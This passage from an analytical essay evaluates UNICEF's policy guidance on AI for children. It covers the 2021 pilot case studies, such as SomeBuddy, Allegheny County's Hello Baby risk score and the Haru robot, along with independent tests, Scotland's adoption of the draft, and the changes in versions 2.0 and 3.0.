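Another argument for separate rules is legal. The joint statement on AI and children's rights published by ITU, the UN telecommunications agency, describes children as "distinct rights holders" whose capacities are still developing. Even good rules for adults would probably not protect a child's right to play.

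UNICEF had good reasons to write guidance specifically for children, but more of the draft's 35 recommendations could have reflected those reasons. Many, such as those on security testing and diverse design teams, would apply to adults with hardly any changes. Others only make sense in guidance for children, such as renewing consent as a child grows up and explaining a system in words that suit the child's age.

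## What the pilots and later versions show

UNICEF asked for comments on the draft and invited governments and companies to try it in their own work and report what worked and what didn't. It published eight case studies in 2021.

### The eight pilots

Five of the projects in UNICEF's *Pilot testing 'Policy Guidance on AI for Children'* were AI systems. SomeBuddy, a Finnish start-up, helps children who report online harassment. Helsinki University Hospital's chatbot, Milli, directs young people to mental health information and services. AutismVR, a virtual reality game by the Nigerian start-up Imìsí 3D, teaches relatives and carers how to talk with autistic children. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a model to decide which families with newborns to offer the most help. Honda's research institute in Japan and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre were developing a robot called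 Haru.

The other three pilots dealt mainly with policy. The fashion retailer H&M reviewed its rules for responsible AI, and the Alan Turing Institute expanded its ethics guide for the British public sector. AI Sweden and its partners helped the cities of Helsingborg, Lund and Malmö compare the draft with local projects, including a chatbot for preschoolers.

Neither these partners nor the people supervising the case studies were neutral. UNICEF found the partners partly through its own network and chose them for their interest in a child-centred approach. Eleonore Pauwels, a senior fellow at the Global Center on Cooperative Security, wrote the case studies on SomeBuddy, Haru and AutismVR under the guidance of Melanie Penagos and Steven Vosloo, two of the draft's four authors.

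The eight published cases may also leave out some projects. AI Sweden's *UNICEF collaboration and pilot studies on AI and children* (2021) describes the Swedish project as one of 15 pilots UNICEF selected. If the other seven stopped because the draft was hard to use, the published cases make it look easier to use than it was.

### SomeBuddy's lawyer

SomeBuddy is for children aged 7 to 18. According to UNICEF's *SomeBuddy case study*, a child logs in under an anonymous user ID and answers written questions about an incident. Software compares the answers with fixed categories of crime, such as defamation, stalking and identity theft. It then drafts a "survival kit" that explains whether the incident looks like a crime and what the child can do next. A lawyer and a social psychologist check the analysis, correct the advice and release it. The kit can include a ready-made message to a parent,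 so the child doesn't have to tell the whole story again.

The draft left open how much authority a human in the loop needs. At SomeBuddy the lawyer has the final say, but UNICEF doesn't report how often the lawyers overruled the software or how long they spent on each case, so it is hard to tell how thorough their review was.

SomeBuddy first tried a chatbot for the interviews, but children were curious and chatted with it, and their hasty answers didn't always convey how serious their cases were. The company replaced the chatbot with a plain questionnaire. It also chose a website over an app, because Nordic pupils often have cheap phones with little memory.

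These are sensible decisions, but SomeBuddy launched in 2019, a year before the draft came out, so the draft can't have influenced its basic design. The results also come from the company itself, which counted over 25,000 users and 2,000 reports of harassment, and estimated savings of €47 million over three years for Finnish schools, health services and courts. If the estimate rests on those 2,000 reports, it comes to about €23,500 per report, which seems high given that SomeBuddy classed only 53% of them as crimes.

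### Hello Baby's risk score

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, launched Hello Baby in 2020 to prevent abuse and neglect of very young children. According to Lysy's *Hello Baby*, a retelling of a federal evaluation, the program's model gives each family a score from 1 to 20, using 59 items of county data such as the baby's birthweight, the mother's age and earlier referrals to child welfare. Its designers at the University of Auckland chose the items because they were related to a child's risk of being removed from home by age three.

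All families can use a phone line and a text service. Neighbourhood family centres also offer help to families with a score of 17 or 18, and teams that include social workers and therapists offer the most intensive help to those with a score of 19 or 20.

The services are voluntary. In its answer to two ethics reviews, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2020) wrote that parents could opt out of the scoring or refuse the services without affecting a child welfare case. In *How to design AI for children*, Pauwels (2021) praised the county for commissioning and publishing the reviews and addressing each recommendation.

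But the county scores every family that doesn't object. The advocacy group NCCPR argues that one of the two reviews set conditions under which an opt-out would be ethical, and that Hello Baby doesn't meet them.

An opt-out also depends on parents knowing about it. Pauwels wrote that the county informs all families, and UNICEF describes a welcome kit with opt-out information that mothers are supposed to get in hospital. But according to Lysy, hospital staff were overwhelmed during the pandemic and may not have given the materials to every family. Unless the county reached those parents in another way, it may have scored some families who didn't know they could refuse. This falls short of UNICEF's draft, which expects parents to consent to the use of young children's data.

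*Hello Baby* (Huhr, Wulczyn and Zhou, 2026) compares babies born during the programme with babies born in the county in earlier years. The researchers found fewer maltreatment investigations and fewer confirmed allegations, but no effect on foster care placements. Because they compared the county only with its own past, other changes, such as the pandemic, could explain part of the drop. They want to see the effect last before they make a stronger causal claim.

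Only about 12% of the families with the highest scores used services such as case management. Lery and Benatar (2026) report in *Hello Baby* that staff had reached 79% of these families by 2023. Of those, 41% enrolled, and 36% of the enrolled families used such services. A small group can account for many investigations, but the low figure makes other explanations more plausible.

The county had already launched Hello Baby and answered its ethics reviewers before the 2021 pilots, so even a clear success would have been evidence for the programme rather than for UNICEF's guidance.

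### Haru and two ideas of fairness

The Haru team set up its pilot to show how the guidance could work in robot design. UNICEF's *Honda Research Institute, Japan / European Commission, Joint Research Centre case study* describes four sessions on fairness with 20 pupils at a high school in Tokyo and 24 at a primary school in eastern Uganda. The children discussed fairness in their own lives, then in stories such as Pinocchio and local tales. Finally, they imagined fair and unfair robots in the roles of gate guard, learning companion, teacher and friend.

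The Ugandan pupils mostly associated unfairness with physical danger and shortage, such as having to sleep outside because the house was overcrowded. The pupils in Tokyo talked more about psychological harm, for example when adults scold children without understanding why they behaved as they did.

The researchers attribute the difference to culture and economic status. This is plausible, but one group was in high school and the other in primary school, so age may also have contributed. Two schools are also too few to represent two countries.

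Children's views did change the design of the robot, Haru. In earlier design work, children wanted to tell Haru personal stories, but only if it didn't pass them on, so the designers added a module that gives children and parents control over private information. Children also wanted to understand what the robot was doing, so Haru now tells them about its sensors and cameras and offers to turn the camera off.

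The findings on fairness were harder to use. Some children connect unfairness with scarcity, but an engineer can't work out from that how a robot should divide its attention between two pupils who both want to play. The team responded with a library of stories from different cultures and a general framework for designers.

Honda has since introduced Haru at a university hospital in Spain and reports that the robot lifts young patients' spirits, though this is the maker's own account.

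### Usability and outcomes

The pilots are fairly good evidence that motivated organisations could use the draft. H&M is perhaps the best example. According to UNICEF's *H&M Group case study*, the company began writing its AI framework in 2018 and based it on human rights. The framework had nine principles and a 30-question checklist for H&M's AI teams, but neither dealt explicitly with children. The company was still revising both when UNICEF published the case study.

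Imìsí 3D tested its game AutismVR with users and consulted autistic children and their carers, as the draft recommends. But UNICEF's *Imìsí 3D case study* reports that the game's IBM speech software had significant trouble with Nigerian and other African accents. A small company can test for unfairness and try to train the software further, but it still depends on its supplier.

The SomeBuddy, Haru and AutismVR pilots each focused on a few of the nine requirements, so they can't show whether an organisation could meet all nine at once. UNICEF's summaries don't mention anyone who halted a system because of the draft.

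The pilots also cannot show that the draft made children better off. Researchers would have to compare children who used a system designed with the draft's help with similar children who used one designed without it. UNICEF asked the partners only to document how they had used the guidance and what they had learned. Haru and AutismVR were prototypes at the time, while SomeBuddy and Hello Baby were already running.

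### Tests by other researchers

Two groups of researchers applied the guidance outside the official pilots. Escobar-Planas and colleagues compared UNICEF's nine requirements with the European Commission's checklist and found that the nine covered all seven European requirements.

Some of UNICEF's requirements are mainly about policy, while the European checklist consists of questions for developers about a particular product. When the researchers wrote advice for makers of chatbots and voice assistants, they started from the European checklist and supplemented it with UNICEF's guidance. This gives some support to the critics who found the draft too general. One of the experts they consulted also said that children should be involved in design only if it doesn't resemble a job.

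The guidance only partly covers the risks of physical machines, some of which Lemaignan and colleagues saw at the British special school. One girl stroked the robot's head and held its hands, and told her father she was sad when it left. The team had expected such attachment and arranged for the robot to say goodbye at a school assembly. Another pupil used a separate entrance to avoid seeing it. A robot in a school corridor is harder to ignore than an app, which a child can close. The robot was in use for only 13 days, which is too short to learn how such attachments develop.

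Neither paper was fully independent of the pilots. Two of the European comparison's three authors worked at the Joint Research Centre, which helped run the Haru pilot. UNICEF's case study on Haru lists all five of the school study's authors as collaborators or contacts.

### Scotland and the limits of uptake

Scotland's government adopted the guidance in its AI strategy in March 2021, when the text was still a draft. Vosloo told UN News that this was partly because Scotland had adopted the Convention on the Rights of the Child into law. But that law took effect only in July 2024, in amended form, after the UK Supreme Court ruled in October 2021 that parts of the original bill exceeded the Scottish Parliament's powers.

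The Scottish Government was already UNICEF's partner in the Data for Children Collaborative, a joint project with the University of Edinburgh, so its adoption of the draft is weaker evidence of the draft's appeal than adoption by a government without such ties would be. UNICEF announced the adoption as a sign of growing interest but gave no example of a Scottish policy or purchase that had changed as a result.

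UNICEF's *Child Centric AI* states that no country has comprehensive AI regulation specifically for children, and that most current measures, such as content filters and age checks, treat children as an afterthought. The 2020 draft made the same criticism of AI policy.

Education companies' policies don't look much better. *ChildAI-Gov* (2026) scored 57 of their privacy and AI policies against UNICEF's guidance and three other frameworks, and found none fully compliant, 24 partially compliant and 33 non-compliant. The average score was under 44 out of 100. This is only rough evidence about UNICEF's influence, because an AI model did much of the scoring, the sample wasn't representative, and the study judged documents rather than products. The study also numbers UNICEF's safety and privacy requirements differently from UNICEF's own lists.

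### Version 2.0

UNICEF launched version 2.0 at an online forum it held with Finland on 30 November and 1 December 2021. UNICEF says it analysed and incorporated the comments from the consultation, but it doesn't list the changes or say which comments led to them. The nine requirements and their order stayed the same.

The pilots had little time to influence the new text. UNICEF published its case study on SomeBuddy in August 2021 and those on Haru and AutismVR in October, though the team may have learned from the partners before then.

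UNICEF responded to the consultation most clearly in separate documents. In 2021 it published AI guides for parents and for teenagers, along with the roadmap for policymakers and the canvas for software teams. Respondents had asked for more help for parents, and the Future of Privacy Forum had suggested practical tools.

Vosloo continued to look for evidence from practice, saying at a session of the UN's Internet Governance Forum that "we really need to learn from what is happening on the ground" (transcript in IGF's *AI & Child Rights*, 2023). Vicky Charisi of the Joint Research Centre then explained that the centre was already working with Honda, and in touch with UNICEF, before it and Honda applied for the Haru pilot.

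### Version 3.0

UNICEF released version 3.0 in December 2025 and cites the spread of generative AI as one reason for the revision. The new version has ten requirements in a very different order.

| Version 3.0 (2025) | Closest match in the 2020 draft |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Regulation, oversight and compliance | No separate requirement; mostly under 6 |
| 2. Safety | 5 |
| 3. Data and privacy | 4 |
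| 4. Non-discrimination and fairness | 3 |
| 5. Transparency, explainability and accountability | 6 |
| 6. Respect for rights through responsible AI practice | 7, on knowledge of AI and children's rights |
| 7. Best interests, development and well-being | 1 |
| 8. Inclusion | 2 |
| 9. Preparing children for AI | 8 |
| 10. An enabling environment | 9 |

The new first requirement is the biggest improvement, because the draft put new laws and oversight bodies near the end of its requirement on transparency. The change also partly meets the respondents' request for a way to make governments act, since a government that claims to follow version 3.0 will find it harder to overlook regulation.

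UNICEF also added material on AI companions, the environmental effects of AI, and AI in armed conflict and cyber operations. A new part on the supply chain covers child labour and illegal content in training data. Another covers AI-generated sexual images of children and intimate images shared without consent. Respondents had asked for more on sexual exploitation and on children with disabilities, and UNICEF now presents better accessibility as one of AI's main opportunities.

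The Leiden scholars got less of what they wanted. The supply chain material deals with one kind of economic exploitation, but the scholars were mainly concerned about the industry's power over the children who use its products. None of the ten requirements is that governments or companies first establish that they need AI. The requirement to prepare children for AI, which they disliked, remains, with "skill" added to its title.

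Supporters' top request in 2020 was to include children, yet inclusion has dropped from second to eighth on UNICEF's list of requirements. This may mean little, since UNICEF doesn't call the list a ranking. For version 3.0, UNICEF also drew on a study with children and caregivers in twelve countries, while its workshops for the 2020 draft reached children in only five. UNICEF lists civil society, governments and academia as participants in the expert consultation for version 3.0, but not companies, which will have to carry out many of the recommendations.

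Vagueness seems to remain a problem. *Computable Gap Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Governance in Children's Centres* analysed 353 sentences from version 3.0 and found that well-being and accountability lacked measurable indicators more often than privacy did. The result is plausible, since it is easier to check whether a company deletes data than whether a child is flourishing. But the method was weak. The scores came from three settings of the same kind of rule-based program, so their close agreement proves little, and they correlated only weakly with the outside texts used to check them.

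### What has changed for children

Some of the additions in version 3.0 were clearly necessary. In 2020, UNICEF recommended that companies build AI to detect images of child sexual abuse. Now people also use AI to make them. Citing a survey in 11 countries, UNICEF USA reports that at least 1.2 million children had their images turned into sexually explicit deepfakes within a year. In some of those countries, this happened to one child in 25.

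UNICEF found that children are adopting AI over three times faster than adults, which makes the 2020 draft's recommendations more urgent. Eastleigh Voice's *UNICEF cautions that children are adopting AI three times faster than adults* reports that the agency responded by asking governments to teach children about AI, support parents, and invest in internet access at home and at school, all of which were already in the draft.

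Companies still don't know how to involve children. In 2021 the Alan Turing Institute found that many public bodies wanted to involve them but were unsure how. UNICEF's *From principles to practice* describes similar doubts about whether children should help test AI systems, when to consult them and how to keep them safe. Participants asked whether synthetic data could reduce the risks of involving children.
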